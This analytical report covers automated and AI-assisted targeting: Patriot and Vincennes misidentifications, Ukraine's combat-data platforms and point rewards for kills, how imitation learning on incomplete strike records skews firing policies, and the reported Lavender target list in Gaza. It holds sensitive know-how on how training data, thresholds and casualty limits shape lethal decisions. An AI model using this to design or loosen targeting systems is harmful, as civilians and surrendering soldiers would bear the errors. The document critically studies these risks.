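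The missing input was the IFF reply. The Tornado's ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode 4 before take-off and found it working, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew that theirs had failed.

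All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have helped, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too.

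In both cases the software had no information, and the rule treated that as a sign of a missile. Missiles do not answer IFF queries, but neither do friendly aircraft with broken transponders. A safer rule could have labelled "no reply" separately and required the crew to seek other evidence before firing. The crew would have had difficulty finding any, because the battery's weak communications left them without a wider picture of the airspace.

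The crew contributed to the accident by trusting the label. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised on generic threats rather than false alarms. The Board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Deferring to an automated classification in this way is often called automation bias, and it can also affect officers who approve target lists drawn up by software. A person had to decide to fire the missile, but that decision was a weak check on the software because the Army had taught that person to accept the symbol on the screen.

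A crew has less reason to trust a missile label when real missiles are rare. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software wrongly labelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile (an invented rate), it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so about a third of all alarms would be false. If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be about 41 false alarms, and more than four in five alarms would be false.

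One aircraft could pass several of the 60 or so US and allied Patriot units, so there were many more chances for error than flights. The Defense Science Board estimated millions of possible observations, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere.

### The other incidents of 2003

In April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Fox News reported that he attacked its radar because the battery had mistakenly tracked his aircraft.

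The F/A-18 case makes it harder to blame the Tornado's loss on one set of bad criteria or one broken transponder. IFF was already known to perform poorly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. The Board also thought Patriot's largely automatic protocol, which the Army would need against a heavy missile attack, was poorly suited to a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

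The protocol worked well against the targets it was built for. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Making the system more reluctant to fire at friendly aircraft could have put some of this success at risk.

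### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing some 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew fired two missiles at it seven minutes later. The captain, Will Rogers, had known about the aircraft as a possible threat for less than four minutes.

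The mistake began with a label. As the airliner crossed the coast, an operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy". Another operator then saw a military IFF code on his display and announced an F-14 fighter. Fogarty's team worked out that he had left his query aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Over the next few minutes, crew members reported that the F-14 was speeding up and diving. The ship's own tapes recorded something else:

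| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Military, matching an F-14 | Civilian throughout |
| Height | 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,900 feet at launch, and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |

Navy medical officers suggested that the man who made most of the reports of a descent had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure he was watching an attack, he unconsciously altered the data to fit. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct height on his console but did not check it. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable.

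One officer on Vincennes stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, which it was, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was no threat.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Under the invented doctrine statement given earlier, the system would not have fired either, because the airliner was too slow and too high. But Rogers was worried about a fighter with bombs, and a rule written for that threat would have needed a much lower minimum speed. Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots, and an Airbus climbed at 350 to 370 knots. Iranian military aircraft had also used civilian IFF codes and followed commercial routes. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of Fogarty's report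 that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type.

The system's data may also have been less clear to the crew than they look on the tapes. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131, the number USS Sides was using. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told, correctly, that it was descending at 450 knots, but by then the number belonged to a US Navy jet. Fogarty had ruled out the possibility that two aircraft shared a number at the same time, but his timeline includes a distant track 4474 at 448 knots, much closer to the speed the crew reported than the airliner's was. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines swapped numbers as a possible explanation. If it is right, the crew had accurate measurements but attributed them to the wrong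 aircraft.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe doubted that the height alone would have settled the question, given the gunfight, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Both accepted that Rogers had acted properly given what he had heard, and Fogarty found that he had stayed within the ROE. As at the checkpoints in Iraq, the rule depended on what the commander believed, so it allowed honest mistakes as well as correct shots.

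The two cases call for different remedies. Telling the Patriot crew to question the display might have saved the Tornado, but the airliner's passengers might have lived if someone on the Vincennes had trusted the display more. An order to keep a human in the loop would not have changed either outcome, because a human decided to fire both times.

### What changed afterwards

After the loss of Flight 655, Fogarty recommended no change to the ROE. His proposals covered airline routes, the wording of radio warnings, displays and training. He asked the Navy to consider adding aircraft altitude to the large screens in front of the captain, which could not show it. He also suggested making the IFF query follow the selected track automatically, and flying practice targets along airline routes so that crews would learn to tell them from airliners.

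He also wanted the United States to tell Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. This would have given airlines a fixed rule that they could know in advance and follow. Crist rejected the message to Iran on the grounds that the international civil aviation authorities were already dealing with the matter.

The British Tornado inquiry led to more work on the aircraft than on the rule. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Board also called for closer coordination between flight planners and those who ran operations. Because the Patriot criteria and ROE were American, the Board asked British liaison officers to track the US response to its own report.

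The US Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted Mode 4 repaired and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It looked to MEADS, a planned successor that the United States later decided not to buy, for better links between batteries and other radars. However, the Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would leave crews less time to use the added control.

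### Why missiles are easier than people

Fixed rules are easier to justify for attacking missiles than for attacking people, mainly because sensors can measure most of the conditions. Speed, height and course largely identify a ballistic missile, whereas a soldier deciding whether a man is a fighter has to consider what the man is doing and why. The Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns show that a missile's measurements can still overlap with those of aircraft. An engineer can narrow a speed range or add a check on the flight path, but has no similar adjustment for hostile intent.

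Correctly identifying a missile also settles more of the legal question than correctly identifying a person. A missile has no civilian status, cannot surrender and has nobody on board, although its debris may still fall on a town. A machine that attacks people may identify a soldier correctly and still be forbidden to shoot him because he has just dropped his weapon or been wounded.

The defender also has some control over the surroundings. An air force can route its pilots away from a battery, give their aircraft transponders and test these after take-off. Airlines publish their timetables. An army can do little of this for the residents of a town. Even in the air, these measures work only partly. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf in 1988, and Fogarty thought it would be hard for individual ships to keep accurate flight schedules.

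Finally, waiting for a person can be the more dangerous choice when a missile is seconds away. The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons reflects this: it requires senior review of new weapons but exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against such attacks. The argument for not waiting is weaker when there is more time. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and the Board thought that using more of it would probably have saved the Tornado.

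## Learning from recorded strikes in Ukraine

People wrote the conditions in Aegis and Patriot, so investigators could read them and find that one was too broad. A system that learns from examples may contain no written conditions to check. Ukraine has collected millions of hours of drone footage since 2022 and now lets companies train AI models on some of its combat data. It also rewards units for strikes proven on video. If engineers used these records to teach a machine when to fire, it might learn the habits of the units that made them, even if those habits departed from their ROE.

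### What Ukraine collects and who may use it

Besides the footage, Ukraine keeps systematic combat statistics, according to The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies*. Much of the material passes through DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system, whose developers also built Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* says the platform holds 5 million annotated frames, which are still images with objects marked and named. The objects the ministry lists are tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones.

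Some summaries of a New York Times report give the figure as five million videos rather than frames, which would be a far larger collection. Five million consecutive frames at 25 frames a second would last less than 56 hours, although the frames could come from much more footage because annotators usually label only occasional frames from a video.

About 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. They pay nothing, but must license any resulting software to the Ukrainian military. Applicants cannot have Russian owners or managers, or be under sanctions. Britain became the first foreign partner in 2026, and its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to submit proposals. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine anonymises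 the data, delays its release and does not let British companies download it. By late November Denmark had also joined, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026). Ukraine was also merging a second platform, on which developers had trained almost 400 models for intercepting drones, into Avengers Labs.

Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, describes a dataset separate from this platform, with more than 500,000 hours of drone video, open to NATO and Ukrainian users. Some of Ukraine's data will also be used far from the front. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a British pilot project that combines it with buried fibre-optic cables to detect protesters and spies near military bases, where guards work under very different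 rules on force.

### What the models do in the field

Their main task is detection. The Ukrainian ministry says that software trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. That figure does not measure false alarms. The head of one company told the New York Times that false signals were below 5 per cent in training, but it is unclear from summaries of the report what the percentage was of. If it was the share of harmless objects that the model flagged, many alarms in the field could be false. Suppose a drone passes 10 military trucks and 200 civilian ones. If it detects 7 of the military trucks and flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones, 10 of its 17 alarms are false.

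Models also guide drones in the last seconds of an attack. An operator picks a target and the drone then adjusts its own course, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The ministry describes another arrangement, in which a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which the ministry does not explain. According to glavnoe.in.ua's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, a soldier can choose a category from the database, such as "tanks", on a menu, and the drone then searches for matching objects. Most AI-equipped drones still need a person to confirm the target, but both sides have used small numbers of fully autonomous attack drones. In July, a Russian drone of this kind killed three people in a town in southern Ukraine.

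No fielded system is publicly known to have learned the decision to fire from recorded strikes. The models that Ukraine has described learned to find and follow objects. The decision to attack comes from an operator or, in the fully autonomous drones, perhaps from a hand-written condition such as "attack if the object is a tank". There may be exceptions that are kept secret. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies* lists the "control of autonomous firing systems" among the uses of AI at the front, but gives no details. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain is considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". Software that ranked targets by learning which ones operators had struck would have learned part of the decision, even if a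 person approved every shot.

### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, also called ePoints, gives units points for hits they can prove. Units spend the points on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online government shop. Laichter's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026) reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year. About 95 per cent of drone units had joined by April 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the programme began as a way to get verified information on hits (hi-tech.ua, *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*, 2026).

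Ukraine classifies the full list of values, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), but officials and newspapers have made some of them public:

| Result | Points | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Infantryman killed | 12 | Still reported in August 2026 |
| Infantryman wounded | 8 | May 2026 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | Still reported in August 2026 |
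| Soldier captured with a drone | 120 | November 2025 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | An early value that may be out of date |
| Jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone shot down | Five times the value of an ordinary Shahed | December 2026 |

The values for wounded soldiers, captures and tanks come, respectively, from NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*, *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*, and an older UNITED24 Media article. In November 2026, National Guard units held 1.7 million points worth $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). A point is therefore worth about $115, and killing an infantryman earns a unit nearly $1,400 worth of equipment.

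The ministry adjusts the point values to influence what units attack. Fedorov claimed that raising the reward for infantry from two points to six had doubled the number killed in a month, according to Euromaidan Press, citing *Politico*. The ministry doubled the points for personnel again in September 2025, and he later said this too had "paid off". The effect is hard to judge from official totals. In 2025, drones hit an average of about 68,000 targets a month, including 20,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded. In March 2026, the figures were about 151,000 and 35,000. More soldiers were hit, but their share of the total fell. The two sets of figures may cover different things, and Russia was also sending forward more small groups of infantry, which gave drone crews more people to aim at.

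Some of the point values could encourage bad decisions. A unit that has wounded a soldier can gain four more points if he dies, although IHL forbids attacking someone whose wounds have put him out of the fight. This incentive is inferred from the values, and does not show that any unit has acted on it. The reward for captures instead encourages units to take soldiers alive. A capture is worth ten kills, so a unit that cared only about points would choose to attempt a capture over a certain kill whenever the chance of success was more than one in ten. Specialists in military law have asked where rewards for completing a mission end and bounties begin, according to Standart's *Британски генерал видя фронта в Украйна и се ужаси!*. Russia calls the Ukrainian scheme dehumanising, but pays its own soldiers cash for destroying equipment.

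### How imitation learning works

Imitation learning starts with recorded pairs, each consisting of a situation s and the action a that a person took in it. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, engineers train a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each situation. They adjust it to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, usually by minimising a loss summed over all the pairs:

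L = −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Suppose the software cannot distinguish between n of the recorded situations, and operators fired in k of them. If the policy fires with probability p, its loss on these records is −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = k/n. The policy therefore learns the proportion of these situations in which operators fired, regardless of whether they should have.

The software can learn only from what was recorded. An operator may have attacked a barn because a radio intercept had placed enemy soldiers inside, but if the record contains only video, the policy may learn to associate barns with firing. Small errors can also build up. If the policy steers a drone slightly off a pilot's usual course, the camera will capture views that are missing from the recordings, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong. Engineers can reduce this problem by running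 the policy in simulation and asking pilots what they would have done at each point.

A detector trained on images labeled "tank" or "truck" learns what tanks and trucks look like, but no rule about when to attack them. If the labels instead record whether the operator struck or held fire, similar training teaches the model an engagement rule.

### Does a learned policy copy practice?

The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

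1. Units apply the rules more loosely than the rules are written.
2. The records contain what the units did.
3. Imitation learning fits a policy to the records.
4. The policy will therefore be as loose as the units.

Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan often applied the rules loosely, although some held their fire when the rules would have excused a shot. Outsiders cannot compare Ukrainian practice with Ukraine's ROE without access to them. Many of the recorded targets are easier to judge than a car at a checkpoint. Ukrainian forces may attack Russian soldiers and military vehicles on sight, except for soldiers who are surrendering or out of the fight. Applying the rules loosely would do the most harm in those cases and around civilians.

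One strike that a unit submitted for points in April 2026 shows how hard these cases can be to judge. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Russian soldier in a field saw the attack drone only when it had almost reached him. He threw his hands above his head and began to run, and the video cut out. Footage from a second drone showed his body. IHL protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he does not try to escape. This soldier might have raised his hands to surrender or by reflex, and he might have been running to get away. A policy trained on this clip would get an example that pairs a man with raised hands with the action "strike".

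The records show only part of what units did. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told soldiers that "we clearly record every single hit", according to the website of the President of Ukraine. Units have much less reason to document a miss or a decision not to fire, because neither earns points. Reconnaissance crews can earn points without firing, but one way is to mark a target for another unit's drone to hit. The records also reflect the point values in force at the time. A policy trained on strikes from early 2025 would have learned from crews who earned two or six points for an infantryman, and it would not adjust when the ministry raised the figure to twelve.

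The third premise describes the mathematics correctly, but it applies only to models trained on decisions, and the Ukrainian models described in public learned from labelled objects. The choice of labels still matters. The ministry's list includes infantry but does not mention wounded or surrendering soldiers, so a detector built only on the listed categories could not alert an operator that a soldier had surrendered. Suspected fighters who wear no uniform, which became an issue in Gaza, are even harder to label.

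Even if all three premises were true, the policy might be more restrained than the units it learned from, because imitation can remove rare abuses. If 5 of 100 operators shoot at surrendering soldiers and the records include all 100 cases, a policy that always takes the more common action will not shoot. Incomplete records can instead make the policy less restrained than the units.

### How missing records change the policy

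Suppose units meet 1,000 ambiguous situations, all of which look the same to the software, and fire in 300 of them, or 30 per cent. The army keeps all 300 strike videos but only 50 of the 700 recordings in which units held their fire. In the data it keeps, units fired in 300 of 350 cases, or 86 per cent.

The recorded odds of firing equal the true odds multiplied by how many times more likely the army is to keep a strike than a held shot. Here the true odds are 3 to 7. The army keeps every strike and one in 14 held shots, so the recorded odds are 3/7 × 14, or 6 to 1.

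The effect on a drone could be larger than the change from 30 to 86 per cent suggests, because software often takes whichever action is more probable. Such software would never fire in this situation if it were trained on all 1,000 cases, but it would fire every time if it were trained on the 350 that the army kept. The army would have to keep more than 300 of the 700 held shots for the software to hold fire.

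All 300 strikes in this example could have complied with the ROE. A learned policy can therefore be far more aggressive than the units it copies, even if those units followed every rule, so the argument's first premise doesn't have to be true for the result to be bad.

### Recording restraint, relabelling and dropping strikes

The obvious remedies have very different effects on these numbers. Suppose that lawyers review the 300 strikes and find that 60 of them broke the rules:

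| Training data | Fire | Hold | Share that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records as kept | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| The 60 unlawful strikes dropped | 240 | 50 | 83% |
| The 60 relabelled "hold" | 240 | 110 | 69% |
| All 1,000 encounters recorded | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| All 1,000 recorded and the 60 relabelled | 240 | 760 | 24% |

Records of operators deciding not to fire help most, but someone has to identify those decisions. Drones film constantly, so video of many such cases probably exists already, but no note records that the operator considered firing or why he decided against it. He may have doubted that the target was lawful, had a weak battery, or seen a better target. A model trained on these cases without the reasons could learn to hold fire at the wrong times. Operators could log their reasons, but they may not have time. The ministry could award points for the logs, but units might then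 invent encounters to earn them.

An easier correction is to count each of the 50 held shots 14 times, which restores the 30 per cent. This works only if someone knows that there were 700 held shots, and if the 50 are typical. They may not be, because units earn so many points for captures that they may film surrenders more carefully than any other form of restraint. A policy would learn little from surrenders about how to treat a man who might be a farmer.

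Lawyers could relabel the strikes with a manageable amount of work. Ukraine counted about 240,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drones in 2025. Reviewing that many strikes at five minutes each would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 lawyers working full-time for a year. The harder problem is that the lawyers would see the video but not know everything the operator knew. The ministry would also have to organise the work, because companies using Avengers Labs do not view the combat footage directly, according to glavnoe.in.ua. Lawyers would have to review the strikes again whenever the ROE changed. Even a lawful strike may be one that a sensible unit would not carry out, as the Rangers' decision about the girl with the goats showed.

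Removing unlawful strikes from the training data is the least effective option, even if the lawyers find every one. It removes the bad examples without replacing them, so the policy generalises from the most similar cases that remain, most of which are strikes in these records. It also depends on a stricter standard of review than investigators applied to checkpoint shootings in Iraq.

Engineers could also avoid training on decisions by using learning only for detection and writing the condition for attacking by hand. Somebody would still have to choose the confidence threshold and the target categories. 24tv.ua's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ* gives armoured vehicles and personnel as examples of such categories. A condition that permits attacks on "personnel" is easy to read, but it would also cover a soldier with his hands up.

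## Target lists and casualty limits in Gaza

A camera can often distinguish a tank from a truck, but not a fighter without a uniform from a civilian. In the war that began in Gaza in October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly used a machine-learning system called Lavender, which scores residents by how closely their data resemble those of known militants. Lavender reportedly learned whom to put on a target list, unlike a policy trained on recorded strikes, which learns when people fired. The Israeli military also loosened its limits on civilian deaths in the month the war began, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the list and how much from the looser limits.

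### What six intelligence officers described

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

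About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers act on the whole list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, only to confirm that the person was a man, because the groups' military wings had no women. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home. The air force then bombed the house, usually with unguided bombs if he was junior.

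One officer said the army would accept up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, and another said 15. It sometimes accepted more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. They said it had previously allowed none in strikes on low-ranking men. US practice against Islamic State was closer to the old Israeli rule. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of that campaign, said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission.

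The accounts conflict on timing. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only a week or two, and stopped because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon. If so, it ended at about the time the army approved the list. By another account, the tracking programs received tens of thousands of names only when ground troops entered Gaza, a few weeks into the war. A senior officer remembered the limit on civilian deaths falling from 15 to five after the first week and then rising again. The number of deaths attributable to the list depends on which account is right.

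### What the Israeli military acknowledges and denies

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the military's full response. The military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. It said that analysts had to verify each target independently and that commanders then judged whether each strike was proportionate.

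The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture from February 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) reports that the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, but could not document when or where officers used it. The lecture is good evidence that such a tool existed before the war, but it doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed the results afterwards.

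There is firmer evidence that the rules changed. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to choose or vet targets. Immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October, the military authorised mid-ranking officers to order strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk. It also removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk each day. From November it tightened the rules, halving the number of civilians who could be put at risk in a strike on a low-level target, but the rules stayed far looser than before the war. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its ROE had changed and maintained that its methods were lawful.

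*NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute in September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in the film that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. According to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*, the film builds on earlier reporting by +972 Magazine and its partners, so it adds witnesses but not independent confirmation. The Guardian's original coverage of Lavender is not independent either, since +972 shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, according to Fortune (2024).

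The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) objected that nobody could verify who the film's anonymous witnesses were. Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* describes a ten-page reply in which the IDF denied ever granting "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* quotes an Israeli military source who listed five stages of a strike: intelligence, planning, legal review, a commander's approval and a possible reassessment in real time. He said the witnesses had typically seen only the intelligence stage.

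This denial and the New York Times report could both be true. An officer who may approve a strike expected to kill 20 civilians does not have to approve it, and IHL still requires him to judge whether it is proportionate. The +972 officers said nobody made this judgement for junior fighters in the first weeks. The disagreement is about whether 20 was a ceiling on an officer's authority or a standing permission. Even the text of the order might not settle this, because officers under pressure could have treated a ceiling as a permission.

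### Four settings

Four settings determined how permissive the process was. Only the training labels and the score threshold lie inside the model.

| Setting | What sources allege | Who supports it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Civil defence workers and staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry counted as Hamas operatives | One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender | It does not use AI to predict who is a militant |
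| Score threshold | Officers lowered it on days when they ran out of targets | One senior officer; the 2023 lecture confirms only that staff set a threshold | Being in Lavender does not make anyone a target |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the person was male | One officer for the time, several for the check | Analysts must verify every target independently |
| Casualty limit | Up to 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter | Two officers, and separately the New York Times | The rules changed, but no fixed number brought automatic approval |

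### Who counted as a fighter

The 2023 lecture described a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers supply examples of one class, here known militants, and leave everyone else unlabelled, so the algorithm has no confirmed civilians to learn from. It then searches the rest of the population for people whose data is similar to the militants'.

A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander suggests which features the algorithm might use. He wrote that a person's rating could rise if, for example, they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changed their phone or address. Fighters may change phones and addresses to avoid surveillance, but people also change them when their homes have been bombed.

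If the training examples include civil defence workers, whom international humanitarian law generally protects as civilians, the model will give high ratings to other people with similar patterns of calls and contacts. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and warns that training labels based on such broad definitions could lead to attacks on civilians.

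Checking the list by hand may not reveal this mistake, because analysts who label a ministry clerk as Hamas in the training data will probably also count him as a correct result when they check the output. The reported 90 per cent measured "affiliation with Hamas", which may be wider than membership of its military wing, so the share of lawful targets could have been lower than that even if the analysts applied their definition perfectly.

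### What a lower threshold does

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A classifier finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It lists 27,000 fighters and 9,700 other people, or 36,700 in all, so 26 per cent of those listed are not fighters. The share is this high despite the low error rate because there are about 32 civilians for every fighter.

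More generally, let b be the share of fighters in the population, t the share of fighters the classifier finds, and f the share of other people it flags. The share of the list who are not fighters is then:

(1 − b)f / [bt + (1 − b)f]

Lowering the threshold raises both t and f. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two use equally invented rates:

| Threshold | Fighters found | Others flagged | People listed | Share who are not fighters |
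|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% (24,000) | 0.3% (2,910) | 26,910 | 11% |
| Middle | 90% (27,000) | 1% (9,700) | 36,700 | 26% |
| Low | 95% (28,500) | 3% (29,100) | 57,600 | 51% |

Each time the threshold is lowered, the added names have a higher error rate than the list as a whole. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 other people, so 93 per cent of the people added are not fighters. Most of the fighters who are easy to recognise were already on the list.

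The 90 per cent accuracy reported for Lavender is a share of the people listed, so it compares with the last column of the table. It would mean about 3,700 wrong names among 37,000. A random sample of 300 names has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so chance alone would not have distorted the figure much. The bigger problem is that the sample describes only the threshold in use when the analysts drew it. The senior officer said that on days without targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the machine produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". Unless analysts took a new sample after each change, they had no reliable error rate for the names it added.

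*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that no outsider has audited the 90 per cent figure. Human Rights Watch's first concern in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva, is that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it.

A rating of 80 also does not necessarily mean that 80 per cent of the people who receive it are fighters. Engineers have to check that by comparing ratings with known cases. This is especially difficult with positive-unlabelled data because nobody knows how many of the unlabelled people are fighters. Engineers therefore cannot convert an order that requires "reasonable certainty" into a score without further testing.

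In the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) discuss their Lavender study, which relies largely on the same journalism. Rehak argues that because officers lowered the threshold to suit the aircraft and bombs available, the targets "never really had a material basis" in law. That goes too far, since someone with a lower score may still be a fighter. But the law requires the same certainty about a person however many aircraft are free, so officers should not have lowered the threshold for that reason.

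### Twenty seconds

Checking that a target is male would catch an error only when the person wrongly listed is a woman. If half of the 9,700 people wrongly listed at the middle threshold were women, the check would remove 4,850 of them and cut the share of errors from 26 to 15 per cent. But the officer who described the check said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

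Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts working 12-hour days could finish in about a month. An hour might still be too short for the process the army had used for senior commanders, in which it cross-checked evidence of a man's role and found out where he lived. Still, the army could probably have reviewed the names more thoroughly if it had been willing to bomb more slowly.

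One officer defended the trade-off, saying a junior militant was not worth the "manpower and time". The senior officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Arkin's supporters make a similar argument about machines and revenge. The argument holds for the scoring, but people chose the threshold and the casualty limit, and they had lived through the same attack. Another officer thought the policy on civilian deaths was so permissive that it "had an element of revenge".

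### Counting the people in a building

A casualty limit depends on an accurate estimate of how many civilians a strike would harm. The military often based this estimate on a "crude statistical model" that relied mainly on phone use, according to New York Times findings that Reuters summarised. Human Rights Watch found related data, apparently published by the military by mistake, with population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census. It also warned that phone data had become less reliable after Israel cut the electricity and strikes damaged the network.

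Suppose such a model starts with the 40 people who lived in a building before the war and reduces that number in line with local phone activity. If activity has fallen by 75 per cent because most residents have fled, the estimate of 10 is about right. If all 40 are still at home and activity fell because phone batteries died, the estimate is still 10, and a strike that could kill 40 people would be allowed under a limit of 20. It would still be allowed if the army halved the limit to 10.

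The limit is the maximum number of civilian deaths allowed in each strike. Rehak says that for 100 targets the system was configured to cause "at least" 1,500 civilian deaths, but a limit of 15 per strike would allow *up to* 1,500. The actual total could be lower, because strikes on men who were alone would kill no bystanders.

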